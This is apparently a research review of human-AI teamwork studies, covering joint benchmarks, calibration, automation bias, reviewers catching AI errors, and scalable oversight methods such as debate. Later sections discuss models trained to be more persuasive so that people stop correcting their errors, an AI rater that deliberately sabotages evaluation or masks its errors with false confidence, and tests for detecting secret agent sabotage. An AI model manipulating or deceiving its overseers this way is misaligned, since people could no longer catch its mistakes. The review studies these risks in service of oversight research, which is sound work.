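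A separate ability would be most useful to an employer if it carried over to other tasks and other AI systems. ChatBench can't show that it does, because each worker answered questions in only one subject, used only one model and took part in only one session. Someone who worked well with Llama on mathematics may not work well with GPT-4o on physics, and nobody has checked whether the same people would perform best a month later.

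The data also include too few answers per person to rank individuals. The typical uncertainty in a person's estimated solo ability (0.91) was larger than the standard deviation between people (0.85). Riedl and Weidmann therefore make claims only about the population. They found no one whom AI could be expected to harm, but exceptions are hard to detect because, with so few answers, the model pulls each person's estimate towards the average.

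Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate how much AI evens out ability, because people who already get most answers right have little room to improve. The AI's own score can also hide differences between people. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) shows that this score acts as a floor in a test where people can use the AI. If an AI gets 87% of the questions right, someone who can solve 40% of the rest would score 92%, and someone who can solve 80% of them would score 97%, so a 40-point difference in skill becomes a five-point difference in score. The ChatBench pairs with GPT-4o scored below its free-text score, so the floor wasn't absolute, but it could still account for some of the reduced spread.

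Both models date from 2024, and a current model would probably leave even less room for people to differ on these questions. Riedl and Weidmann nevertheless expect stronger models to make collaborative skill more valuable, especially across diverse tasks. They base this on differences between questions, but a stronger model may not have the same effect as an easier question. One part of collaborative skill is knowing when to rely on an AI. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI whose reliability varies from task to task, finds that this part instead becomes less valuable as the AI becomes more reliable, because there are fewer bad answers to avoid. Skill at explaining a problem to an AI could still become more valuable.

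### Knowing how good you are

Part of working well with AI may be a skill that people also use without it. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) studied calibration, or how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who is 75% confident on average and right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated by this measure. An overconfident person will tend to reject good advice, and an underconfident person will tend to accept bad advice.

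The researchers had 732 people look at 160 photographs and estimate the probability that the person shown was over 21. A random two-thirds of participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The researchers measured ability and calibration on the other half, so they had far more evidence about each person than ChatBench's three solo questions provide.

AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points from a baseline of 65.5%, and people with lower ability gained more. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more. The estimated gain was nearly 10 points for people with low ability and good calibration, but only about 3 points for people with high ability and poor calibration. Of the people who used AI, 68% did worse than they would have by copying the AI's estimates.

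Calibration could also affect how much AI evens out performance. AI reduced the gap between people at the 75th and 25th percentiles by 34%, and Caplin and colleagues estimate that the reduction would have been 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. The least able participants stood to gain the most from AI but were also among the worst calibrated.

The experimenters randomly assigned the AI but not calibration, so well-calibrated people may have benefited for some other reason. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers tried to calibrate participants' self-confidence. The calibrated group more often went with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI, and their final accuracy exceeded the AI's 75%. Participants without calibration didn't beat the AI. But the calibrated group was already 78% accurate before seeing the AI's advice, so much of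 its advantage came from better solo answers.

The evidence from professionals is weaker. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays and found the same pattern as the photograph experiment, which Martin co-authored. Each standard deviation of better calibration went with an additional gain from AI of 0.49 percentage points. That is almost as large as the average gain, but the average was only 0.52 points, from 90.1% to 90.6%. The association was also no longer statistically significant under another common measure of calibration.

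Researchers can measure calibration without involving an AI. If calibration explains much of the difference between people who use AI well and people who don't, collaborative ability is separate from knowledge but not specific to AI. ChatBench could provide a first test because its workers rated their confidence before each question, though only on a three-level scale.

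## How should a test of human-AI teams be built?

ChatBench and most of the other experiments described so far were one-off studies. In two position papers, researchers argue that AI developers should routinely test models with people. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call such tests centaur evaluations, after the chess term for a person who plays with a computer's help. Kulveit and colleagues made a similar case a year later and proposed a list of things to measure.

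Both papers assume that developers improve whatever benchmarks reward, and argue that rewarding models for doing tasks without people will lead developers to build systems that replace people. Haupt and Brynjolfsson want joint tests to shift developers' effort towards systems that help people with their work. Kulveit and colleagues cite economic research in which technologies that complement workers' skills tend to raise wages, while those that replace workers can lower them. They also expect team tests to reward abilities that most benchmarks ignore, such as asking a clarifying question, admitting uncertainty or helping the user learn.

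The claim about abilities is easier to believe, since a model that prompted participants for missing symptoms might have helped them in the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues. The claim about wages depends on much more than how developers test models. If a tool lets one translator do the work of two, it augments that translator's work greatly, but an agency may then employ half as many translators.

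### What the two proposals would measure

According to the project page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, the designer of a centaur evaluation has to settle three things: which people take part and what training they get, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result. The designer also sets two budgets. K is the model's tokens or computation, and L is the minutes of human time. Performance with model i is then

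Y = fᵢ(K, L)

The AI-alone score is fᵢ(K, 0), the solo human score is fᵢ(0, L) and the joint score is fᵢ(K, L). A joint score means little without a time limit. Suppose a model scores 60 alone, 72 with ten minutes of a person's help and 75 with twenty. The first ten minutes add an average of 1.2 points each and the next ten only 0.3, so a firm might reasonably stop at ten. The Stanford lab, which is still preparing its own centaur evaluations, recommends reporting these marginal values for tokens as well as minutes.

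Kulveit and colleagues sort their measures into three groups. Team performance covers the quality, speed, consistency and novelty of the work. Outcomes for the person include learning, mental effort, a sense of control and appropriate reliance on the AI. Collaborative fluency covers how much communication the work takes, whether the partners understand each other and how well they recover from mistakes. The weight given to each measure would depend on the work. Smooth turn-taking matters when two partners write a program together, and ease of revision matters more when an AI drafts a document for someone to edit later.

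If a test has many measures, a developer can advertise whichever one improved. Chang and colleagues guarded against this in ChatBench by publicly registering their main analyses in advance.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose three tiers of testing. Developers would keep using ordinary benchmarks to screen a model's basic abilities. They would use simulated users to compare designs quickly, and real participants when a system is close to deployment or when nobody yet knows how teams perform in a field. Some safety researchers already consider what a person could do with a model when they check whether it could help someone design a biological weapon. Kulveit and colleagues argue that testing the model alone would greatly underestimate that danger.

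They suggest a first test in which programmers fix real problems reported in open-source software. The test would compare a person alone, an AI alone, a person working alongside the AI, and a person and an AI working at different times. It would record the number of problems solved and how often people were right to accept or overrule the AI. Participants would also solve separate problems without AI before and after the session, to show whether working with the AI had improved their skills.

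### Designing a fair comparison

People, models and pairs should all attempt the same items, because otherwise a difference in difficulty can look like good or bad teamwork. The AI should have the same freedom when working alone as when working with a person, including room to write out its reasoning, which made a large difference to GPT-4o's AI-alone score in ChatBench. People can't attempt the same item afresh twice, so each participant should answer some items alone and different ones with AI, and the two sets should be swapped for other participants.

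Random assignment keeps users' skill from being mistaken for the model's quality. If people choose their own model, the most skilled users may pick the strongest one, making it look better than it is. ChatBench avoided this by randomly assigning each worker a model, a subject and a set of questions.

The items also need to be treated as a sample of the tasks that users will face. Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 people but had only ten medical scenarios. Suppose the benefit of AI varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average over ten scenarios then has a standard error of 20/√10, or 6.3 points, however many people take part. With 100 scenarios it would be 2 points. More generally,

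standard error² = s²(items)/number of items + s²(people)/number of people + s²(other noise)/number of answers

An analysis that leaves out the first term will exaggerate how well the result carries over to new tasks. A test of general team ability would also need several kinds of task. Giving every team the same AI can distort the correlations between scores on those tasks.

Participants should get to practise, with feedback, on items that don't count towards the score. Without practice, the test partly measures how people cope with an unfamiliar tool. Experiments have given conflicting results on how much feedback helps, so reporting scores from before and after practice would be useful.

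The results also depend on who takes part. Online workers gained less from AI than other participants in the 2026 meta-analysis, and a test that uses them may overestimate or underestimate how well radiologists will do. The Stanford lab also allows contests in which developers bring their own human partners. Such a contest could reveal excellent ways of working, but it would mix the model's quality with the partner's skill and provide little information about ordinary users. Kulveit and colleagues consider skill at working with AI such an important confounder that they would measure it first.

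The model version, its instructions and its tools also have to stay fixed. If a supplier updates the model halfway through, the average result describes neither version. Comparisons between years are harder still, because people also get better at using AI. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* reports experiments in which professionals used models with randomly varied amounts of training computation. It attributes about 56% of the yearly reduction in task time to computation, and the other 44% to a combination of better model designs, better software and users' own learning. To separate improvements in the model from improvements in its users, a tester could give some of the new participants the old model.

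### Simulated users

Testing with people is slow, so developers want a program that behaves like a user. Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to build the simulated user mentioned earlier. It reads a question and writes an opening message to a chatbot. After each reply, it either writes another message or gives a final answer.

The researchers trained the simulated user on real conversations about 237 of ChatBench's questions. Each message a worker sent was one training example, and so was the worker's final answer. They then had the simulated user hold ten new conversations with each chatbot about each of the other 159 questions. The table compares how well different scores predicted real workers' accuracy from question to question.

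| Predictor | Correlation, workers with GPT-4o | Correlation, workers with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| AI-alone score, free text | .49 | .61 |
| Simulated user before training | .41 | .39 |
| Simulated user after training | .63 | .65 |

Training raised the correlation by 22 points for GPT-4o and 26 for Llama. But the untrained simulator predicted people's results less well than the AI-alone score, which requires no simulated user. Even after training, the simulator's estimates of workers' accuracy on a question were off by 15 to 17 percentage points on average, partly because of noise in the workers' own scores.

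The untrained simulator failed mainly because it made too few of the mistakes people make, so it overestimated how well people would do, as the simulated patients did in the medical experiment. Kulveit and colleagues add that simulated users probably underrepresent people's biases, fatigue, emotions and variety. They would use simulated users to screen designs but not to replace real participants.

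Training simulated users on real conversations fixes some of this, but the training and test data came from the same study and the same two chatbots. A developer wants to know how well people will do with a model they have never used. Researchers could check whether a simulated user can predict that by training it on conversations with some models and testing it on conversations with another.

### Benchmarks that already include people

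*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 322 real jobs from Upwork, the online freelance marketplace where the researchers work. The jobs were simple, with a fixed price and clear requirements. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job, and an AI agent passed only if its work met every criterion they labelled critical or important. When an agent failed, an expert could explain what was wrong under each criterion, and the agent tried again.

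| Model | Jobs completed at first attempt | After one round of feedback | Retried jobs that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19% |

These gains of 11 to 14 points can't all be credited to the experts, because the comparison is with a first attempt, not a second attempt made without feedback. The feedback also told the agent which criteria it had failed to meet, and the second attempt was graded on those same criteria. A client who doesn't yet know what they want couldn't give such precise help. The table also has no score for humans working alone, so it can't show synergy.

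UpBench does offer a useful way to decide whether a person's help is worth paying for. If a completed job is worth V, its expected net value is the chance of success times V, minus the cost. Help pays for itself when V exceeds

(cost with help − cost without) / (success rate with help − success rate without)

If a round of feedback and another attempt cost $10, the break-even job value for Claude Sonnet 4 would be $10/0.115, or about $87. For jobs worth less than that, the client would do better to skip the feedback and accept the risk of failure.

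*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models do a task themselves with how well they advise a weaker worker. Across seven work tasks, the two rankings were only modestly correlated, and on five of the tasks the model that did the task best was not the best adviser. On three tasks the worker did best with no advice, and only one model's advice helped on average. These results support testing how well a model assists separately from how well it works alone. But a panel of models judged the results, and the worker was itself a language model, so a person might use or ignore the same advice quite differently.

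Other projects involve people but don't produce a joint score for the person and the AI. Prolific, a company that recruits study participants, has a leaderboard called *HUMAINE*, in which people talk to two anonymous models and choose the better one. Kulveit and colleagues also mention Anthropic's Economic Index, which classified 52% of tasks as augmenting human work in 2026, up from 47% in 2025. *HUMAINE* measures which models people prefer and the Economic Index measures how people use AI, but neither measures whether people did better work with it.

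### Cost, delay and variation between people

The cost of a team test depends mostly on whose time it takes. ChatBench paid its workers a base rate of $5, so its main experiment with 650 people cost $3,250 before bonuses and fees, a trivial amount for an AI developer. A test of professional work would cost much more. The median project in the Remote Labor Index takes 11.5 hours, so 200 people each doing one project of that length would need 2,300 hours.

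Kulveit and colleagues reply that developers could share testing platforms and recruit participants through specialised companies, as drug developers do for clinical trials. The Stanford lab suggests comparing models inside products that people already use. That would be cheap and realistic, but a company often can't tell whether a customer's final answer was right, and it rarely has a score for people working alone. Neither approach removes the delay. The tiers help because a developer can discard most versions of a model before involving anyone, although a poor simulated user might lead it to discard the version that people would have found most helpful.

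People also differ from one another, which makes small differences between models hard to detect. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 18 points, a test with separate groups needs about 200 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, and about 1,270 per model for a 2-point difference. Having each person use both models can greatly reduce the number needed. If each person's two scores correlate at .5, about 100 people in total would be enough to detect the 5-point difference, compared with about 400 in separate groups. The order of the models should then be random, because people may carry over what they learned from the first one. Some of the variation between people is also worth studying, since a good assistant should adapt to different users.

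### Could a model raise joint scores by persuading people?

If team tests change AI development, developers will train models to score well on them. A model can do this by becoming more persuasive. In the earlier 100-question example, someone who accepts half of the AI's good advice and rejects all of its bad advice gets 69 right. If training made the model so convincing that this person always agreed with it, the joint score would rise four points to the AI's own 73, but the person would no longer correct the ten AI errors they used to catch.

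Kulveit and colleagues come closest to addressing this problem when they discuss training on signals from chat logs. They say a developer must first check that such a signal measures what it is supposed to. That check would help with a signal such as how satisfied users sound, but it isn't enough in the example, where the joint score is accurate and persuasion still raises it.

Reporting accuracy separately for the questions that the AI gets wrong would expose the change. The example has 27 such questions, and the pair's accuracy on them would fall from 37% to zero. Rewarding only positive synergy would also help, because a person who agrees with everything the AI says can never do better than the AI alone. The risk is greater in open-ended work, where there is no answer key and a person judges the result, because a persuasive model could score higher even when it is wrong. A model trained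 with simulated users may also learn what convinces the simulator, so the final test needs real people who took no part in the training.

### Does chess show that team tests measure a passing stage?

An accurate team test could also soon become irrelevant if the next model leaves people with nothing to add. Something close to that has happened in chess. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the following year Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which players may consult chess programs, called engines, during the game. The engine was expected to calculate and check tactics, and the person to supply strategic judgement and long-term plans (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*).

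Teams that could combine several people and engines competed in freestyle chess tournaments from 2005 to 2008. They outperformed both the best humans and the best machines, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024). Their advantage is less clear when the quality of their moves is measured. Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a stronger engine from 2013 to compare 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the 2013 engine's choice of move, but they did slightly worse on the average size of their errors. Many of the engines had more thinking time than the teams, so the comparison may understate what people added.

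As engines improved, people contributed in other ways. Krakowski and colleagues, cited by Ciancarini and Pareschi, studied conventional, centaur and engine tournaments. They found that once strong engines were involved, ordinary chess skill predicted results less well, and skill at choosing and configuring engines became important. According to *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the person's main job was to decide which engine to trust when engines disagreed. Engines then became so strong that this no longer made sense. New kinds of engine later made it useful to choose between them again, but by then a program could do it.

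People seem to have kept an advantage longest in correspondence chess, where players have almost unlimited time and may use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023), who had won the 32nd world championship, describes an earlier game in which engines favoured a line that kept an extra pawn but led to a drawn ending. Edwards found another move that led to a winning ending, too far ahead for the engines of the time to calculate. Engines based on neural networks have since removed most such chances. Edwards won the championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error, while the winner of the fifth championship had twelve more wins than losses. Strong events now sometimes end without a single win.

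Two nearly perfect players will usually draw whether or not anyone helps them, so all those draws can't show whether people make a small contribution. *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?* suggests, with low confidence, that people still help by telling the engine which opening lines to analyse. A better test would match an expert with an engine against a novice with the same engine and equal computing power, starting from positions where a win is still possible.

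Shoresh also combined Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, with Maia, a program trained to imitate human moves. The simulated team showed high potential for synergy in principle, so a weaker player's choices can still be useful to a much stronger one. But a real person has to recognise when their own move is better. Ciancarini and Pareschi note that when an engine is much stronger than a person, the person has far more opportunities to spoil its choice than to improve it.

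For tasks like chess, team tests probably do measure a passing stage. In correspondence chess, by Edwards's account, that stage lasted until about 2021, more than two decades after Deep Blue's victory. It may be much shorter where models improve faster. But chess gives the engine everything it needs: the whole board, fixed rules and an agreed goal. In other tasks, a patient knows about symptoms that a model can't see, and a client may not have decided what they want. Even a better model would still need their answers to its questions.

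Team tests should also be repeated because people may stop adding anything to the AI's work. Chess players could see their role changing because people, engines and teams all competed. An employer who has only benchmark scores can't tell when staff have begun to make a model's work worse. Repeated tests that score people alone, the AI alone and the two together would show synergy shrinking and then turning negative. The employer could then stop asking staff to review work where their changes no longer help.

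## How well do people working with AI catch its mistakes?

Average accuracy is the wrong score for a person whose job is to catch an AI's mistakes, because it counts every error equally. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who accepts everything catches none of the errors and leaves accuracy at 95%. A more critical reviewer corrects 40% of the errors, or 20, but also wrongly overturns 3% of the 950 right answers, or 28.5 on average. Accuracy falls to about 94.2%, which is worse than with no reviewer. But a missed error, such as an untreated tumour, may do far more harm than a wrong override, such as an unnecessary second scan. The critical reviewer is the better choice if a missed error is more than about 1.4 times (28.5/20) as harmful as a wrong override.

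More generally, if e is the AI's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and f is the share of its right answers that the reviewer overturns, reviewing pays when

cost of a missed error / cost of a wrong override > (1 − e) × f / (e × d)

The formula leaves out the reviewer's time. To use it, a manager needs to know d and f separately.

### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

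Researchers often measure errors of commission by counting how many people abandon a right answer after seeing wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's, which corrected 29 wrong answers and made 38 right ones wrong. The paper divides 38 by 560 and reports automation bias of about 7%. But the 560 include all the cases in which the AI was right, where nobody could make this mistake, so the rate must have been higher among cases where the pathologist was right and the AI was wrong.

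Counting how often people switch answers after seeing the AI's advice also misses cases in which the AI repeats a person's own mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes research in which such advice reinforced pathologists' wrong estimates. They treated the AI's agreement as an independent second opinion, although it was based on the same evidence as their own estimates.

People can also trust an AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Automation bias rates were 9.0% at the academy and 3.9% among the public, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people helped by an AI lie detector that was 90% accurate were right only 76% of the time, so they must have overturned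 at least 14 correct verdicts out of every 100 it gave.

The safety report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

### Checking the work of language models

Researchers can measure detection most cleanly by planting errors, because they then know how many there are to find. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a language model's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. In the 1,000-case example, experts with these overall rates would catch 22 errors and wrongly flag 95 correct answers, so checking would be worthwhile only if a missed error did at least 4.3 times as much harm as a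 false alarm. The experts also rarely changed their own ratings, even when they disagreed with the AI's. An organisation that counts flags may therefore overestimate how many errors get corrected.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) follows a person who ran X-ray experiments with a team of AI agents. The person detected 12% of the agents' recorded errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. Nobody knows the total number of errors in real work, and this record of corrections leaves out those that neither the person nor the agents noticed. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person looked at graphs and judged whether the results made physical sense.

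Programmers can be confident in an AI agent's work without having checked the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. Those who missed a silent defect were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) also found that people who read a detailed list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences.

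These results may not carry over to ordinary jobs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. A programmer who will maintain code for years has more reason to check it closely than a study participant who will never see it again.

### Can a non-expert supervise a model that knows more?

Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise an AI that is better than they are at the task. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment that used sandwiching, a method in which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. Participants could question the model freely while answering exam questions from MMLU and questions about a long story that they had only five minutes to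 read.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone (best method) | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People's confidence, alone | 54% | 38% |
| People's confidence, with the model | 80% | 75% |

The pairs showed synergy on both tasks. Most of the added confidence was justified, although on the exam questions people's confidence went from slightly below their accuracy to slightly above it. The pairs must have correctly answered at least some of the questions that the model got wrong alone, but Bowman and colleagues don't report how many, or how many of the model's right answers people rejected. The results come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded a fifth person from each group for doing too well without the model.

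*Confirmation bias* includes a reanalysis of these data. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They may simply have answered what they knew and deferred on the rest. That strategy can produce synergy without any skill at spotting errors, and it will stop working once the model knows everything the person knows. (Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless.)

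The same paper reports two new experiments on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose these subjects because participants would know little about them. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, talked to GPT-3.5 and answered again. The model's own answer was right for three of the four, and the participants knew only that it was usually right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model.

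The model was wrong once for each participant, or 192 times, and people ended up with the right answer in 72 of those cases (38%). Their overall accuracy implies that they got about 18% of the other questions wrong, although the model had them right. The 38% overstates how often people caught errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model gave the right answer during the conversation, leaving no error to catch. In another 40, participants had drawn out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several questions.

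Talking to the model made people more confident in its answer even when the answer was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. A rise in confidence was therefore only a weak sign that the answer was right.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read answers written by GPT-4, which were again right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes checking each one online. Half also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written. The list didn't help. Accuracy was 73% with it and 74% without. Experts had judged only about 40% of the points likely to be useful.

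After doing their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But a search on a hard legal question may turn up misleading pages whatever the searcher believes. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to randomly withhold GPT-4's answer from some people. They did recruit a group who worked without AI, which also scored 73%, but it had only ten people and was not randomly assigned. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers.

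### Critiques and debates

An AI can also help a reviewer by pointing out possible flaws. CriticGPT, a 2024 model from OpenAI, wrote critiques of computer code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that people with CriticGPT did better than people alone, but not better than CriticGPT alone. It also mentions a trade-off in CriticGPT's critiques between comprehensiveness and hallucination. A critic that reports more real flaws also invents more, so it can increase both detection and false alarms.

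In a debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend against an opponent that knows as much as the model making it. Most of the evidence for debate comes from comparing it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Researchers usually have the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it scores 50%. *Confirmation bias* describes one such experiment, in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

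Outside the laboratory, a good model gives its best answer, so a judge who agrees with it is usually right. To be useful, a debate must therefore make judges more accurate than they would be if they simply read that answer. *Confirmation bias* reported in 2025 that there was no known published test in which any oversight method had done this with human judges and a leading model.

Debate may still help when the model is wrong, which is when checking matters most. In their first experiment, half of the participants read arguments for both answers before talking to the model. These participants were more accurate when the model was wrong, and their accuracy didn't fall by a similar amount when it was right. The effect on overall accuracy was not significant, since the model was wrong in only a quarter of cases. The researchers also hadn't planned to analyze the cases where the model was right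 and wrong separately. Reading both sides made people's probability estimates less accurate, probably because it left them less sure of answers that were mostly right.

Jain and colleagues tested a one-round debate about whether sentences written by an AI were true. The debate neither misled people when the AI was wrong nor helped them when the AI was right, so they may have ignored the debate. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier experiments that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as the contents of a document.

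### Combining human and AI ratings

Jain and colleagues, most of them then at Google DeepMind, also tried dividing the work between people and AI. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and had an AI with a search engine rate each as accurate or inaccurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of online workers was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the workers' ratings for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

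The researchers then tested nine kinds of help on the low-confidence sentences. When workers saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they got at least 84% of the sentences right that the AI had right, compared with 71% for workers without help. But they did significantly worse than workers without help on the sentences the AI had wrong. One kind of help avoided this trade-off by showing only search results and selected quotations:

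| Sentences the AI had | Workers without help | Workers with search results and quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| Wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% |

The best form of help in the study raised the accuracy of the combined system to 91.3%. It reduced false alarms but did not clearly improve detection of the AI's mistakes, because the improvement on sentences the AI had wrong was not significant.

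*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found a similar benefit in a legal task. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit, and the reviewers checked whether the filings met the legal requirements. An AI that cited the relevant passages raised their accuracy by 6% and cut their time by more than 25%. They made fewer false positives, and there was no evidence that they missed more. In both cases, people could check a quotation much faster than they could find it. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* likewise suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task.

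The benefit at Google DeepMind didn't last. By a later round, workers from the same pool had more practice, and their average accuracy without help had risen from 75% to 83%. Quotations no longer improved their ratings, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made their ratings worse. A company that tests such a tool on new staff could keep using it after it starts to make their work less accurate.

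### Results with models from 2025 and 2026

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people and GPT-5-mini on questions ranging from science to detecting deception. The AI was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. Combining their answers by confidence added only 0.4 percentage points. On the questions where the AI was least confident, some people saw its two most likely answers with explanations. This help raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI's own answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, but only the larger gain was statistically significant.

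Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether a household robot's plan was safe or a chatbot was lying. For each item, they used the most common answer among three people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided one form of help, a list of up to three possible answers with reasons. Gemini 3 Flash provided the other, splitting the question into smaller ones and filling in most of the answers. The table gives the results per 1,000 items.

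| | AI errors | Errors people got right | AI's right answers people got wrong | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet: people without help | 347 | 127 | 155 | 62.5% |
| Sonnet: people with help | 347 | 71 | 107 | 61.7% |
| Gemini: people without help | 366 | 132 | 142 | 62.5% |
| Gemini: people with help | 366 | 80 | 69 | 64.5% |

Help from Gemini raised people's accuracy by two points. With it, they correctly answered 52 fewer of the questions Gemini got wrong, but they also wrongly answered 73 fewer of the questions it got right. If missing an AI error is more than 1.4 times (73/52) as harmful as overriding a right answer, people without help were the better checkers despite their lower accuracy. With Sonnet, people without help were better checkers even if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

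On a test of lie detection, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they may have found its reasons for the wrong answer more convincing. On a set of unsafe robot plans, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

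The experiment's records don't show that people were randomly assigned to the conditions, so the groups may have differed in skill. The AI's errors in the table come from models working alone, and on two of the eight datasets those models could search the web while the versions that helped people could not. But the pattern is consistent with the losses under one-way advice that Riedl and Weidmann found in older data.

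When people worked without help, their errors were less correlated with either model's errors (.41) than the two models' errors were with each other (.60). A person could therefore add more to Sonnet's judgement than Gemini could, even though people were slightly less accurate than Gemini. On one group of household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. The selection ceiling for people and Sonnet was 78.0%, nearly 13 percentage points above Sonnet alone.

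Nobody has found a reliable way to reach that ceiling. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing, each with several rules for choosing between the person's answer and the AI's. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, it scored on average 0.3 points lower than always using whichever of the two was better overall.

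### What happens as the AI outgrows its checker?

A fixed amount of human error becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Suppose the critical reviewer from the 1,000-case example keeps correcting 40% of errors and overturning 3% of right answers:

| AI's error rate | Errors caught per 1,000 cases | Wrong overrides | A missed error must cost at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 28.5 | 1.4 times a wrong override |
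| 1% | 4 | 29.7 | 7.4 times |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 30.0 | 75 times |

The real change could be worse, because the remaining errors are probably harder to spot. If reviewers overturned fewer answers, they would also catch fewer errors, unless they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Reviewing only the cases where the AI is unsure avoids much of this problem. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI was wrong on about 40% of the sentences that went to people. At that error rate, workers who saw quotations caught enough errors, with few enough false alarms, to make review worthwhile even if a missed error was only half as bad as a wrong override. But only about 111 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were in the group that people reviewed. The AI was confident enough about the rest that no person would have seen them.

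This method also depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. On the three deception tests used by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. An AI that is hiding something could also report high confidence.

Jain and colleagues give three reasons to keep people involved even if AI raters become more accurate overall. First, people may have different weaknesses from an AI, so it would be harder for a model in training to fool both. Second, human preferences are the standard for some judgements, such as which of two replies a user would want. Third, an AI rater might deliberately sabotage the process. Better models could weaken the first reason but not the second. The third gets stronger as models become more capable, but it only supports human review if people can detect sabotage. On SHADE-Arena, a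 test of detecting whether an agent is secretly carrying out sabotage, the majority vote in the study by Xu and colleagues was right on 42% of items and the AI on 58%.

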